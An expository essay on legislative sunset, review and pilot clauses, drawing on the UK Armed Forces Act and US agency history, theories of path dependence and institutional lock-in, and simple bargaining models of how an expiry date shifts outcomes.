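# Sunset and review clauses and the lock-in of institutions

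## What sunset, review and pilot clauses are

A sunset clause ends a law, a power or a public body on a set date unless the legislature acts to keep it. The Armed Forces Act 2006, the basis of military discipline in the United Kingdom, has such a clause. It contains the rules on enlistment, command, service offences and courts martial. Under section 382, as set out in *Duration of Armed Forces Act 2006* (2021), the whole Act expires after one year, but the government can extend it by up to a year at a time. It does so through an Order in Council, a formal instrument of the Crown, after both Houses of Parliament have approved a draft. *The Armed Forces Act (Continuation) Order 2014* (2014), for example, moved the expiry date from 2 November 2014 to 2 November 2015. No order can extend the Act beyond the end of 2026. After that, a new Act of Parliament is required, and the Ministry of Defence's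 *Armed Forces Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026) states that the forces have needed one every five years since the 1950s.

If Parliament missed the date, the duty of service personnel to obey lawful commands would no longer have effect, and nor would the powers that enforce it, according to Johnny Mercer, a former defence minister quoted in RUSI's *The UK's New Armed Forces Bill*. The bill to prevent this entered the House of Commons in January 2026 and would allow yearly renewals up to the end of 2031. In October, the House of Lords defeated the government on it over standards in military housing, as Forces News reported in *Armed Forces Bill*. On 27 November, about five weeks before the final date, UK Parliament's page for the *Armed Forces Bill* (2026) still listed it as a bill, with the two Houses exchanging amendments.

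### What happens if nobody acts?

UK Parliament's *Sunset clause* says that legislatures use sunset clauses when they want the chance to decide on a law's merits again after a fixed period. Other devices are also meant to bring about a second decision, and people often confuse their names. Most can be told apart by what happens if nobody acts.

Sunset clauses and sunset laws both end whatever they cover unless someone acts to renew it. A sunset law is a general statute that puts many agencies or rules on a timetable of review and expiry. The Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* distinguishes the two by where the expiry date is written, since a sunset clause is part of one statute and ends all or part of it, while a sunset law applies to agencies that other statutes created. The usual example is Texas, where a legislative commission reviews agencies in rotation. A sunset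 law therefore covers agencies whose founders never considered an end date, and they are reviewed on schedule whether or not anyone has complained about them.

A review clause requires an evaluation by a set date but leaves the law in force whatever the evaluation finds. Members of Parliament who want evidence on a policy often propose such clauses. One proposed for the Armed Forces Bill, reproduced by Westminster Brief, would require the Secretary of State to gather data on veterans who ask local authorities for help with housing, compare the data with the two previous years, and lay a report before Parliament by 31 March each year. The report would have no direct legal effect. The wider practice of assessing the consequences of laws already in force is called post-legislative scrutiny, the term used in WFD's *Post-legislative scrutiny*.

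The number of sunset laws depends on whether the term includes reviews that carry no threat of termination. In *Federal Sunset Proposals*, written for the Congressional Research Service, McMurtry (2002) left Kentucky out of her tally of US state sunset laws because its reviews of regulatory agencies carried no automatic termination. She put Georgia, Indiana and Kansas in a doubtful group because they had kept the evaluations but dropped the termination. *The Status of Sunset in the States* (1982), published by Common Cause, the citizens' lobby that popularised the idea, also made the threat of automatic termination part of the definition.

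A pilot programme is a measure limited in time and scope and adopted to learn whether to extend it. Asking what happens if no one acts is less useful for telling a pilot from a law with a sunset clause, since a pilot also normally stops on its end date. But the ordinary rule applies outside the pilot throughout, and it covers the participants again when the pilot ends. A pilot can therefore provide a comparison between people inside and outside it, which is not built into a nationwide law with an end date.

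### The parts of a clause

McMurtry divides a sunset measure into an action-forcing mechanism, which carries the threat of elimination, and a framework for evaluating past performance. A finer division is useful because clauses with the same label can differ in almost every respect.

A sunset clause may end a whole body. The Cato Institute's *Sunrises without Sunsets* gives the example of the Resolution Trust Corporation, a US federal agency that was due to close at the end of 1995 after six years. A clause may also end one power inside a law that otherwise lasts. The UK's pensions law of April 2026 contains a power to make pension schemes meet investment targets. After months of deadlock between the Houses, the government accepted limits on that power, including a sunset in 2032 and full repeal in 2035, according to Investment International's *Pension Schemes Bill passes through parliament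 after mandation 'ping pong'*. Other clauses end a single rule, such as the ten-year ban on assault weapons in the US crime law of 1994, or end funding. McMurtry thinks that ending an agency's budget authority after a specified time is perhaps the most common mechanism.

A law with a sunset clause may end on a calendar date, after a set period from its passage, or at some event. The US Alien and Sedition Acts of 1798 contained a clause tied to the end of John Adams's presidency, which the Mercatus Center treats as an arguable forerunner of the modern sunset clause. The *Continuance of Act* clause in an English statute from the reign of William and Mary set it to last for three years and then to the end of the next session of Parliament, so the law could not expire before Parliament had met and had a chance to renew it. UK Parliament's *Temporary laws* (2022), a Commons standing order that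 goes back to 1811, requires drafters to state the precise duration of any temporary law in a distinct clause or subsection.

Clauses also differ in who must evaluate the law and by what standard. Section 382 of the Armed Forces Act requires no evaluation, so Parliament votes on whatever information it has. Colorado's 1976 sunset law is more demanding. *Legislative Oversight of Regulatory Agencies* (Woodard and Howe, 1989) describes its premise: the state should end any regulatory agency or statutory restriction that is not necessary for public protection. An honest, busy and well-run agency can fail that standard, even though it would pass a standard of efficiency.

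How hard renewal is depends on who decides and by what vote. If renewal takes a statute, anyone who can block a bill can block the renewal, and anyone who wants something else from the bill has a reason to hold it up. An Order in Council needs only a majority in each House to approve one sentence. The Armed Forces Act combines the two, with an easy decision every year and a harder one every fifth year. Parliament has the law itself open for amendment only in the fifth year, and governments have used that occasion to add other measures. The 2026 bill, for example, would also set up a new housing body for the forces and extend the authority of defence personnel to stop drones.

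Last, when a body ends, someone has to deal with its staff contracts and records, and with people who may be halfway through a case or still hold one of its licences. Colorado gives a terminated agency one more year to wind up its affairs. If the agency issues a licence during that year that will outlast it, it must refund a proportionate part of the fee. A clause without such provisions leaves these matters to general law or improvisation, and the prospect of disorder can become an argument for renewal.

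### Hard cases

The US federal budget is the most confusing case because Congress passes two kinds of law called authorisations, as the Congressional Budget Office's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations* (2026) explains. Enabling legislation creates an agency or programme and sets guidelines for how it operates. An authorisation of appropriations guides the committees that allocate money on how much funding lawmakers have in mind. This guidance often has an end date, and often expires. In its final report for 2026, published on 28 August, the office counted 1,447 authorisations of appropriations that had expired before 2026, and it tied 512 of them to $494 billion in appropriations for the year. Another 308 were set to expire before the end of 2026.

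The office identified no appropriation for the remaining 935 expired authorisations, though it cautions that other money may be available for the same activities. The $494 billion is therefore best read as the amount the office could trace. RealClearInvestigations' *Waste of the Day* (2026) puts the count for fiscal year 2025 at 1,326, calls these "zombie" programmes and gives the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission as an example.

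Congress did not end most of these programmes, although the nickname suggests that it did. When an authorisation of appropriations expires, the enabling law can remain in force, the agency keeps its powers, and Congress can go on voting it money. House and Senate rules may restrict lawmakers from considering an appropriation without a current authorisation, but Congress has often waived or suspended these rules. By the test of inaction, then, an authorisation of appropriations with an end date is not a sunset clause for the agency. It is closer to a review clause, except that it does not require a review. The count is still useful evidence that legislators let many dates pass when little happens on them.

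A fixed term for the head of an agency limits only that person's appointment, so it is not a sunset clause for the agency. If nobody acts when the term ends, the post falls vacant or a deputy fills it, and the agency keeps the same powers, budget and rules. The end of the term prompts a decision about who should lead the agency, which may well change how it behaves, but not about whether it should exist.

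A sunset clause can apply to an emergency order or to the power to make such orders. Some emergency orders lapse automatically after some weeks, a device that also appears in bills on frontier AI. The power to make them remains in law, so the same official can issue a new order the next morning unless the statute forbids it. By contrast, Prospect's *Coronavirus and parliament* (2020) describes several sunset clauses in the Coronavirus Act 2020 itself, which were meant to limit how long the government's radical powers would last.

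A new president can revoke an executive order with a signature, which makes it far easier to undo than a statute. But this power is not a sunset clause, because the order continues indefinitely if nobody acts. Ease of repeal and automatic expiry are separate properties, and a law can have either without the other. The Armed Forces Act expires by default, and continuing it beyond each five-year period takes a full Act of Parliament.

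### Where the idea came from

Temporary laws are much older than the term "sunset". In the last six parliaments of Elizabeth I, thirty-one acts had time limits, and the usual formula kept them in force until the end of the next parliament's next session. Parliament then renewed expiring statutes in batches by listing them in a continuance act, and it could let one lapse by leaving it off the list. For the army, regular renewal became a constitutional principle. The Ministry of Defence notes that the legislation that allows the army to exist as a disciplined force has required regular renewal by Act of Parliament since the Bill of Rights of 1688.

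American colonial and early state legislatures also put end dates in laws, though they did so less over time. In *Why Do Legislatures Use Sunset Provisions?*, Dorssom studied the thirteen original colonies and states from 1757 to 1795 and found that legislatures with paid members were 37 percent less likely to pass laws with sunset provisions. She argues that inexperienced legislatures were less sure how their policies would turn out, so they passed temporary laws as a hedge. This explanation is plausible, but the statistics can't confirm it, because paid legislatures also tended to have longer-serving members and to be more active.

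The modern version arose from a different worry, the ageing of agencies. William O. Douglas, who chaired the US Securities and Exchange Commission before he joined the Supreme Court, urged President Franklin Roosevelt to abolish every agency within ten years of its creation, because the industries it regulated would otherwise capture it. According to Douglas's account in McMurtry's report, Roosevelt roared with delight but did nothing. Illinois Issues' *Sunset Laws* (1977) quotes Douglas's view that an agency does its creative work in its first decade or never.

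In 1969 the political scientist Theodore Lowi proposed a "tenure of statutes" act in his book *The End of Liberalism*. He argued that Congress passed laws so vague that organised interests could bargain over their meaning afterwards. He thought that if an agency's statute expired after ten years, legislators would have to rewrite it in light of how it had been used, and the new law would be clearer. Common Cause took up the idea in the 1970s under the name "sunset". Decades later, in *Lowi's Intent and the Origin of Sunset*, Lowi complained that the reformers had kept almost nothing of his purpose. They wanted a smaller and more efficient government, but he had not wanted to reduce it.

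Colorado passed the first state sunset law in 1976, after the local chapter of Common Cause grew frustrated with attempts to reform the state's regulatory structure. Thirty-six states had some version by 1982. Senator Joseph Biden introduced the first federal sunset bill in July 1975. In 1978 the Senate voted 87 to 1 for a bill that would have required Congress to review nearly all federal programmes at least once every ten years, but it did not become law.

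Lowi and the Colorado reformers would judge the same clause differently. A legislature that renews every agency has achieved nothing if the aim is fewer agencies, but it may have succeeded if the aim is better law, provided that legislators really did reconsider and were able to change what they found wanting. The second aim raises the more general question of whether such clauses keep an institution open to change. They are meant to prevent lock-in, in which an arrangement persists because it has become hard to leave, even if a better one is available. Legislators who wrote end dates and review duties into laws and bills on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) in 2025 and 2026 were betting that a date in the founding text could limit that difficulty.

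## Why institutions become hard to change

Political scientists usually explain lock-in by path dependence, in which early steps make later steps in the same direction more likely, so that order and timing shape the outcome. An institution can become hard to leave for several reasons, and a sunset or review date in a statute affects only some of them. Most of the relevant work belongs to historical institutionalism. In *Historical Institutionalism in Comparative Politics* (1999), Thelen contrasts this school, which studies how institutions grow out of particular historical processes, with rational choice theory, which treats them mainly as ways to help people coordinate.

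### From keyboards to institutions

The idea came from the economics of technology. In the 1980s Brian Arthur and Paul David argued that some technologies become more useful to each user as more people adopt them, so a small early lead can grow until rivals have no market left. The winner may not be the best technology in the long run. The QWERTY keyboard is the usual example. As more typists learned the layout, employers had more reason to buy machines that used it, which gave new typists more reason to learn it. Economists say that an arrangement has increasing returns, or positive feedback, if its benefits grow the longer or more widely people use it. *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson, 2000) brought the argument into political science.

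An urn containing one red and one blue ball illustrates such a process. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another ball of the same colour, and repeats. The first draw is red with probability 1/2. If it is red, the urn then holds two reds and one blue, so the second draw is red with probability 2/3. After two reds, the probability of a third is 3/4. The probability of three reds in a row is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4, compared with 1/8 for three heads in a row with a fair coin, where no toss affects the next. Three draws from the urn give both colours half the time, whereas three coin tosses give both heads and tails three-quarters of the time.

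As the drawing continues, the share of red balls settles, but nobody can predict where. The first draw moves the share from one half to two thirds or one third, while the hundredth moves it by less than one percentage point. Early accidents stay in the urn as extra balls, whereas they would average out over many coin tosses. Unlike most institutions, the urn can settle at any mixture of colours. Pierson thinks that models with only two possible end-states probably come closer to most social cases.

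Arthur traced increasing returns to four features of a technology and its surroundings, and the economist Douglass North argued that institutions have all of them. A new licensing agency, for example, has set-up costs, such as hiring inspectors and building a register, and the money spent is a reason to keep the same agency. Learning effects appear as staff and applicants get better at the procedures. Coordination effects arise when insurers, courts and training colleges fit their own rules to the licence. People who expect the licence to last also invest in getting one, which helps it last, and Arthur calls this adaptive expectations. North thought the feedback was strongest across groups of institutions that had adapted to one another. He also stressed that people adapt to bad institutions as readily as to good ones, and will invest in becoming good pirates if the rules reward piracy.

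Neither colour in the urn is worth more than the other, so the example cannot explain how a worse arrangement survives. Suppose instead that body A starts with a yearly yield of 10 and gains 1 a year as people learn to use it. Body B would have started at 12 and gained 2 a year, but the legislature founded A. Five years later, A yields 15. Switching to B, which would start at 12, would lose the public 3 in the first year, 2 in the second and 1 in the third. Both bodies would yield 18 in the fourth year, and B would yield more each year after that. B's extra yield would make up for the total loss of 6 only by the end of the seventh year. A politician facing election within four years of the switch would see losses and no gain before the vote.

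The result depends heavily on when the legislature considers the switch. After two years A yields 12, and switching to B would not reduce the yield. After ten years A yields 20, and B would need eight years to catch up. The case for an early review is weaker than these figures suggest, because after two years few people could have evidence that B would improve faster. An evaluator who compared only the starting yields would report a tie. An expiry date affects when legislators have to decide but not these numbers, and they may reasonably decide to keep A.

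### Why politics is more prone to lock-in

Pierson argues that politics has more of this feedback than markets do and weaker means of correcting it, partly because political action is mostly collective. Joining a new party or pressure group makes sense only if many others will join too, so people tend to back organisations that they expect to last. Pierson cites Theda Skocpol's data on 58 American voluntary associations, nearly all of which had at some time enrolled more than 1 percent of the population (0.5 percent for single-sex groups). Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above that threshold for at least five decades, and ten were still above it around the end of the twentieth century. Because the data cover only organisations that had already succeeded, they show how long large associations last but little about how many small ones fail.

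Political rules are also dense, and they bind people who dislike them. An employee with a bad boss can look for another job, but a firm that dislikes its regulator usually can't choose a different one. People plan their lives around such rules. In *Historical Institutionalism in Rationalist and Sociological Perspective*, Hall gives the example of citizens who have adjusted their saving and spending to a pension scheme. They will welcome reforms that improve the scheme and resist any that make their earlier choices unprofitable.

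Political authority adds a kind of feedback that technologies lack. Those who hold it can rewrite the rules in their own favour and use the extra power to do so again, until their opponents stop trying. This can make an institution harder to replace without making it any better, unlike A in the arithmetic above, which became harder to replace because it became more useful.

Politics also has no equivalent of a price or a profit figure, so it is often hard to see whether an agency is failing, and harder still to see which part of it is responsible. People also tend to notice evidence that fits what they already believe. Hall adds that legislators may keep a rule that hurts them today because they can't foresee how a new one would affect them on other issues later. He thinks experience gives people more confidence in a reform than theory does. An expiry date doesn't provide that experience,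 but a pilot programme can. An evaluation can help if the agency's results are measurable, though Pierson doubts they often are.

Even when politicians recognise a mistake, they have reasons to leave it alone. The drawbacks of changing course come early, and the benefits often arrive under a successor. In 1981 David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director, declined to take on the long-term deficit in Social Security because he did not want to spend political capital on "some other guy's problem" in 2010.

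Some institutions are hard to change because their founders wanted them to be. Terry Moe, a political scientist whom Pierson quotes, argues that politicians expect their rivals to take office one day, so they "purposely create structures that even they cannot control" to keep those rivals from controlling an agency. Founders may also limit their own power so that others will trust them. For example, an economy may grow faster if the monarch gives parliament control over taxes and can no longer seize people's earnings at will. This is an argument against sunset clauses in some settings, since a promise with an end date is worth less to anyone who must invest beyond it.

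One advantage governments have over markets is that they can order everyone to change at the same time. Pierson's example is Britain's move to the metric system, which he considers a modest example because the switch itself was cheap and the main difficulty was getting everyone to make it together. If people keep an arrangement only because everyone else does, a single decision on a known date could free them from it. It would do much less about lost skills or the power of incumbents.

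### Critical junctures and reactions

A critical juncture is a short period in which several outcomes are possible and the choice made has lasting effects. Mahoney and Thelen, in *Explaining Institutional Change*, cite Giovanni Capoccia and Daniel Kelemen for the view that the usual constraints on action ease in such periods. Pierson distinguishes the juncture from the feedback that follows, because only the feedback explains why the choice lasted. He also points out that small events can start a path if they happen at the right time, so participants may not notice that they are in a juncture.

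A sunset clause can be understood as an attempt to schedule another opportunity for change. It reopens the formal decision, but by then the agency has staff and clients who were not there at the founding, and the legislature is choosing between a known body and a hypothetical one.

James Mahoney distinguishes self-reinforcing sequences, in which each step encourages another in the same direction, from reactive sequences, in which each event provokes a response that may lead somewhere else. Pierson reserves the term path dependence for self-reinforcing sequences, because he thinks the broader usage often means little more than that history matters. His definition is clearer, but it leaves out much of what happens to agencies. In *The Politics of Agency Termination*, Lewis (2002) describes how the US Bureau of Agricultural Economics made enemies through its work. Its cotton price forecasts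 annoyed members of Congress, a community survey in Mississippi angered Southern conservatives over race, and the conservative Farm Bureau Federation opposed the bureau throughout. When Dwight Eisenhower became president, his agriculture secretary abolished it and gave its functions to two other services.

### Is inefficient lock-in common?

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubt that path dependence often leaves people worse off than they needed to be. In Pierson's account, they argue that if people chose as well as they could with the information they had, and only hindsight shows a better choice, the mistake was unavoidable. They see no point in calling such an outcome inefficient. For them, the errors that matter are "remediable" ones, which people could have avoided or put right. They think markets make these rare, because an investor can buy the patent on a technology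 that promises higher long-run returns, carry the early losses and keep the later profits. In the arithmetic above, somebody would lend B's founders the 6.

Critics of Arthur and David have also disputed the facts of several famous cases, denying that the superior technology lost. Pierson leaves the dispute about markets to economists. He argues that the remedy does not carry over to institutions because nobody can patent a court system or a regulator, so no investor will cover the losses of moving to a better one. The institutions that make investors far-sighted, such as property rights and capital markets, also had to be established in the first place.

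Pierson's reply explains why a correction that may work in markets is largely missing from politics, but he doesn't count how often legislatures are stuck with bad institutions. He also concedes that remediability is probably the right test for policy, because knowing that path dependence exists is little use if no one can tell in advance which path is bad. Sunset clauses are policy, so they have to meet this test. Unless legislators have a feasible alternative on the expiry date and some reason to think it better, renewal is the sensible choice, even if historians later decide that the institution was a mistake.

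### Change without repeal

A different objection is that institutions change a great deal while their formal rules stay in place. Mahoney and Thelen begin with the British House of Lords, which the early Labour Party wanted to abolish. Labour had several chances to do so in the twentieth century but never did. A Liberal government cut the chamber's powers in 1911, a Conservative one added life peers in 1958, and a Labour government later removed most of the hereditary members. By the early 2000s, this aristocratic chamber had become a notable defender of civil liberties.

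Mahoney and Thelen trace such change to the gap between a rule and its application. Rules distribute resources, so the people who lose by them keep looking for chances to change them, and no rule is precise enough to settle every case. One of their examples is the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which Congress made weak, more or less on purpose, in the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Its officials then worked with civil rights groups to bring cases to court, and the judges read the law so broadly that it became one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world.

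Thelen and Wolfgang Streeck had earlier described four types of gradual change. Mahoney and Thelen argue that the type to expect depends on whether defenders of the old rules can veto change and how much discretion the rules leave to the people who apply them.

| Type | What happens | Where to expect it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | New rules replace the old ones, suddenly or slowly | Weak vetoes, little discretion | Market institutions that compete with state control in China and Cuba |
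| Layering | New rules join the old ones and alter their effect | Strong vetoes, little discretion | Voluntary pensions alongside public schemes in Europe |
| Drift | The rules stay the same while conditions change | Strong vetoes, much discretion | Japanese electoral districts that did not follow voters to the cities |
| Conversion | The rules stay the same but people apply them to new ends | Weak vetoes, much discretion | The commerce clause of the US Constitution as a basis for civil rights law |

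This amends the theory of path dependence more than it refutes it, because Mahoney and Thelen expect layering and drift where vetoes are strong and formal rules are therefore hard to repeal. But it complicates the case for an expiry date. Drift depends on inaction, since the old rule stays in force while its effects change. A sunset clause changes the reversion point, which is what happens if decision-makers agree on nothing, so the rule lapses unless they renew it. Conversion is harder to catch, because a legislature that renews the same text also renews the way officials and courts have come to interpret and apply it, perhaps without noticing. Renewal can also be an occasion for layering, as with the new housing body in the Armed Forces Bill.

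Capoccia, in *When do institutions “bite”?*, worries that theories of gradual change make institutions look too easy to change. If people can reinterpret any rule and rebuild any coalition, it becomes unclear what the institutions themselves contribute. He therefore looks for conditions under which institutions do constrain people. One is that many connected laws share the same categories. Since 1949, West German and then German law has distinguished legitimate politics from activity that threatens the liberal democratic order. This distinction appears in the rules on parties, associations, free expression and public employment. People argued fiercely in the 1970s about the political vetting of civil servants, and an attempt to ban a far-right party, begun in 2001, failed in court. Neither changed the basic rules much. If a sunset clause had ended any one of these laws, the others would still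 have contained the same distinction.

Capoccia's other condition is control over timing. If a scandal creates demand for reform but incumbents decide when to act, they can promise reform, appoint a committee and wait until the public loses interest. In the Netherlands in the mid-1990s, press attention to shareholders' rights led the government to call for less protection for large shareholders. The government negotiated with managers' associations for two years and reached a compromise close to the managers' position. By then attention had faded, and further lobbying stopped even the compromise from becoming law.

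A fixed expiry date takes away some of this control, because incumbents can't postpone the date without passing an extension. Capoccia does not make this argument himself, but it seems to me the strongest one for expiry dates that can be drawn from his work.

The weakness of a sunset clause is that its date, chosen years earlier, may fall when few people are paying attention. On a technical subject in a quiet year, most participants in the renewal will be people who depend on the institution.

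### How long US agencies and programmes last

If lock-in were the normal fate of institutions, governments would hardly ever close an agency. Herbert Kaufman's 1976 study compared the US agencies that existed in 1923 with those that existed in 1973. About 15 percent of the 1923 agencies were terminated over those fifty years, or roughly a third of 1 percent a year. Closures seemed even rarer in Lewis's summary of the study, which gives 27 terminations among 421 agencies. But that total overstates survival because it includes agencies founded between the two dates, and a comparison of two snapshots can't record the closure of any of these.

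Lewis objects that Kaufman missed every agency that was created and terminated between his snapshots, which biased his sample towards durable ones. Kaufman also looked only at executive departments, where agencies may be safer than independent commissions. Lewis instead used the *United States Government Manual*, which lists terminated agencies in an appendix, to follow 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997. By the end of 1997, 251 had been terminated. Lewis gives this as 62 percent, but 251 of 426 is 59 percent, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*. His data cover 6,550 agency-years, so the average risk of termination was about 3.8 percent a year, more than ten times the rate for Kaufman's agencies of 1923.

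Some of the agencies Lewis counts as terminated partly survived. He leaves out agencies that only changed their name or moved whole into a larger body, but he includes those whose name, location and functions all changed, even if their staff and some of their work carried on. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, for example, it created the Surface Transportation Board to take over the remaining functions. His sample also includes bodies that were designed to be temporary, such as the Resolution Trust Corporation. Lewis accepts that the federal government rarely gives up an activity once a law provides for it. The policy behind an agency can therefore stay locked in after the agency is gone.

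Berry, Burden and Howell's *After Enactment* (2010) tracked programmes instead of agencies and found that restructurings and terminations were common among the 2,059 federal domestic programmes enacted between 1971 and 2003. According to Good Authority's *The policy consequences of the 2010 election*, the probability that Congress would end a programme doubled if the majority that enacted it had lost 10 percent of its seats across both chambers, and fell by 80 percent if that majority had gained 10 percent. Terminations also jumped in Reagan's first year, according to the University of Chicago's *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*.

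Lewis, too, names political turnover as one of the main causes of termination. This fits the reactive sequences better than the self-reinforcing ones, and it suggests that evidence about performance may matter less than advocates of review clauses hope. In the early 1950s, for example, both parties in Congress agreed that lending at the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal agency, had problems, but the Democrats wanted to reorganise the agency and the Republicans wanted to abolish it.

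Politicians can also have sound reasons to hesitate before ending an agency. In *Political Learning from Rare Events*, Carpenter and Lewis argue that the decision is irreversible and a replacement is expensive. If so, it can make sense to keep a doubtful agency for a while and see whether it fails again. How long an agency lasts therefore doesn't prove that it was locked in or that it was easy to end. None of these counts of survivors compares the institution with a better one that people could have had, as the definition of lock-in requires.

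The political scientist Eric Patashnik told the Niskanen Center that programmes are most vulnerable in their first decade. Citing Berry and colleagues, he put the chance that a programme would end or change form in that period at 4 to 5 percent a year. At that rate, between a third and two fifths would do so within ten years. Older programmes may be safer because of increasing returns, as users and officials adapt to them. But the same pattern could appear without any programme becoming more entrenched, if weak ones ended sooner. In either case, the ten-year term that Douglas and Lowi favoured would bring a programme up for decision at about the age when Congress becomes less likely to change it.

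## How an expiry date changes the bargaining

The case for an end date in a founding law has four premises, each of which holds only for some laws. Even a poor arrangement can survive merely because repeal is hard. With an end date, the arrangement ends by default. Its supporters must then win a vote to keep it, and the people who vote will use what they have learned since the founding.

### The premises and the objections

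The argument from inertia dates back to the First US Congress, which debated whether a tax on imports should have an end date. Some members thought it unnecessary because a later Congress could always repeal the tax. Elbridge Gerry replied that the president or a single house could block a repeal, and the supporters of an end date won (Gersen 2007, *Temporary Legislation*). Gerry was right about the rules, but inertia protects a law only while someone who can block its repeal still prefers it to the alternatives. Congress repealed the Bankruptcy Act of 1800, for example, after three years, when it had two more to run.

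An end date changes the default, and Gersen notes that this is the only formal difference between temporary and permanent laws. But it may not change anyone's behaviour if everyone expects a routine renewal. Legislators can also postpone the decision. In late 2005, Congress extended the expiring powers of the USA PATRIOT Act, the 2001 anti-terrorism law, for three months, and it renewed most of them in March 2006.

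In *Federalist* 26, Alexander Hamilton defended the constitutional rule that limits military appropriations to two years. He argued that legislators would have to decide again whether to keep an army and vote on it in front of their constituents, and that the opposition would use the occasion to alert the public. However, when an agency will expire unless legislators pass a statute to renew it, inaction favors its opponents. A minority too weak to abolish the agency may still be able to block its renewal.

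Legislators may also ignore the evidence available to them. Congress extended the targeted jobs tax credit, a subsidy to employers, despite extensive evidence that it had little or no effect on hiring. But it let a tax exclusion for employer-provided legal services expire in 1992. Gersen concludes from such cases that neither automatic renewal nor automatic termination is the norm.

### A worked example

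A simple model shows how the reversion point, the outcome if nobody can agree, affects the bargain. Suppose the strictness of a regulatory regime is measured on a scale starting at 0, which means no regulatory body. The current law is at 7, the legislature's ideal is 4, and the president's is 8. Each prefers the outcome nearer to its ideal, and both must agree to any new law.

A permanent law at 7 changes only if the legislature and the president agree. The legislature would gain from any level between 1 and 7, but the president would gain only from a level between 7 and 9, so the law stays at 7. If it had stood at 10, both would have agreed to lower it, even without an end date.

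Now suppose the law has an expiry date and policy goes to 0 if it lapses. The president's ideal is 8 away from 0 but only 4 away from the legislature's ideal, so he will accept if the legislature proposes 4. If he makes the proposal instead, the legislature will accept anything less than 4 away from its ideal, because a lapse is 4 away. He can therefore obtain almost 8.

The expiry date has made the law looser in one case and stricter in the other. A legislature that wanted a lighter regime could end up with a heavier one than the permanent law would have given it. The result depends largely on who writes the renewal bill. Congress writes its own bills, which suggests an outcome closer to what the legislature wants, whereas ministers write most bills in parliamentary systems.

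If there is also a third party with a veto and an ideal of 0, such as a second chamber, it can't achieve anything under the permanent law, because the president blocks every reduction. Once the law is due to expire, the third party gets its ideal by refusing every proposal. The body ends, although the legislature and the president would both have preferred any level between 0 and 8 to having no body.

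The founders could set the outcome of a lapse at 2 instead of 0, so that a smaller body survives, perhaps with a duty to collect reports but no power to punish. The president could then obtain no more than about 6, because the legislature would be only 2 away from its ideal if nothing passed. The third party could still block a renewal, but the smaller body would continue.

| If nothing passes | Legislature proposes | President proposes | With a third veto at 0 |
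|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (permanent law) | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 0 (the body ends) | 4 | Almost 8 | 0 |
| 2 (a smaller body survives) | 4 | Almost 6 | 2 |

The opposite approach is a default that everyone dislikes. *Sunsets Are for Suckers* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022) mentions a proposal for a "penalty default", a deliberately bad law that takes effect if legislators fail to act. It would give even the third party in the example a reason to negotiate. But if negotiations fail anyway, the public has to live with the bad law.

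In a real legislature, the third party may let the renewal pass in exchange for something it wants on an unrelated matter. The example therefore overstates how often such a veto would end a body, and leaves out what the body's supporters would have to concede to keep it.

### Gersen's case for temporary laws

Gersen distinguishes enactment costs, which a law's supporters bear when it passes, from maintenance costs, which they bear afterwards in resisting repeal or amendment. He expects a temporary law to be easier to pass at first than a permanent one, but harder to keep in the year it expires, because its supporters must then pass a statute again, which is harder than blocking a repeal. Between those dates, a short temporary law has low maintenance costs. Opponents of a three-year law have little reason to spend effort on repealing it in the second year, when they can try to stop its renewal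 in the third. Both sides will at first treat a ten-year law much as if it were permanent.

Whether a temporary law takes more total effort than a permanent one depends partly on how heavily politicians discount the future. Suppose a permanent law would take its supporters 10 units of effort, while a five-year version would take 6 now and 6 again at renewal. If they discount at 5 percent a year, the renewal counts as 4.7 today, for a total of 10.7. At 10 percent, the renewal counts as 3.7, for a total of 9.7, slightly less than the permanent law. Gersen concludes that neither form inherently takes more effort. But a temporary law always moves some of the work to later legislators, which may appeal to those in office now.

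An expiry date also limits what later legislators can do with their time. Gersen cites a finding that about 56 percent of congressional committee chairs in 1992 faced significant constraints on their agenda because statutes were about to expire. An aide on the House Interior Committee gave the example of the Price-Anderson Act, which limits liability for nuclear accidents. The founders can use an expiry date to make a future committee consider their law, but this also gives the committee a chance to rewrite it.

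Gersen puts more weight on information. If legislators are likely to get a policy wrong at first, a second decision gives them a chance to correct it. He thinks this is especially useful after a frightening event, when people tend to overestimate the risk of another and politicians can't easily refuse to act. A temporary law lets them respond at once and postpone the long-term commitment until the fear has faded. He doesn't assume that every such response is an overreaction, since the public may have worried too little before the event.

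Gersen's third point about information concerns lobbyists, who often know more than legislators about how a rule would affect their industry. If a law will come up for renewal, legislators can punish a group that misled them the first time. He compares this with venture capital, where investors pay in stages so they can abandon a disappointing project. He concedes that investors can specify milestones more easily than legislators.

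These advantages depend on how uncertain the original decision was. When it was probably right, renewing the law takes effort, teaches legislators little and gives opponents a chance to end a good law. Legislators may also examine a bill less carefully because it is temporary, in which case the end date causes some of the mistakes it is supposed to correct.

A temporary law can produce misleading evidence. Firms may rush to use a tax benefit before it ends, which makes it appear more effective than a permanent one would be. If a rule requires expensive changes, firms may put them off in the hope that the rule will lapse, which makes it appear less effective. Gersen points out that legislators would then tend to extend the tax benefit when they should end it, and end the rule when they should extend it. He therefore expects temporary laws to work better when new knowledge comes from outside,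 such as from scientific research, than when it comes from watching how people respond to the law.

### What the formal models add

The worked example treats each bargain as the last. Under a permanent law, however, whatever the parties agree on today becomes the reversion point for their next disagreement. Dziuda and Loeper (2016), in *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*, show that this makes the parties disagree more often than they would if the reversion point were fixed independently of their agreements.

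Suppose the law stands at 4 and a crisis leads the legislature to want 7 for one year, after which it will want 4 again. The president wants 8 throughout. Both would gain this year from moving to 7. But next year the president would refuse to return to 4, so the legislature may refuse to move to 7 now. A clause that restored the old law after a year would remove this reason for refusing.

The result depends on three assumptions in a 2011 draft by Dziuda and Loeper: preferences change over time, the parties' interests differ to some extent, and the last agreement stays in force until they reach another. If the parties are patient enough, they may never agree on anything, even when their preferences are very similar, because patient parties give more weight to their future bargaining positions. Dziuda and Loeper use the model to explain why legislators may react slowly to economic shocks. The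 model supports temporary measures especially where needs are likely to change and returning to the old law would be tolerable.

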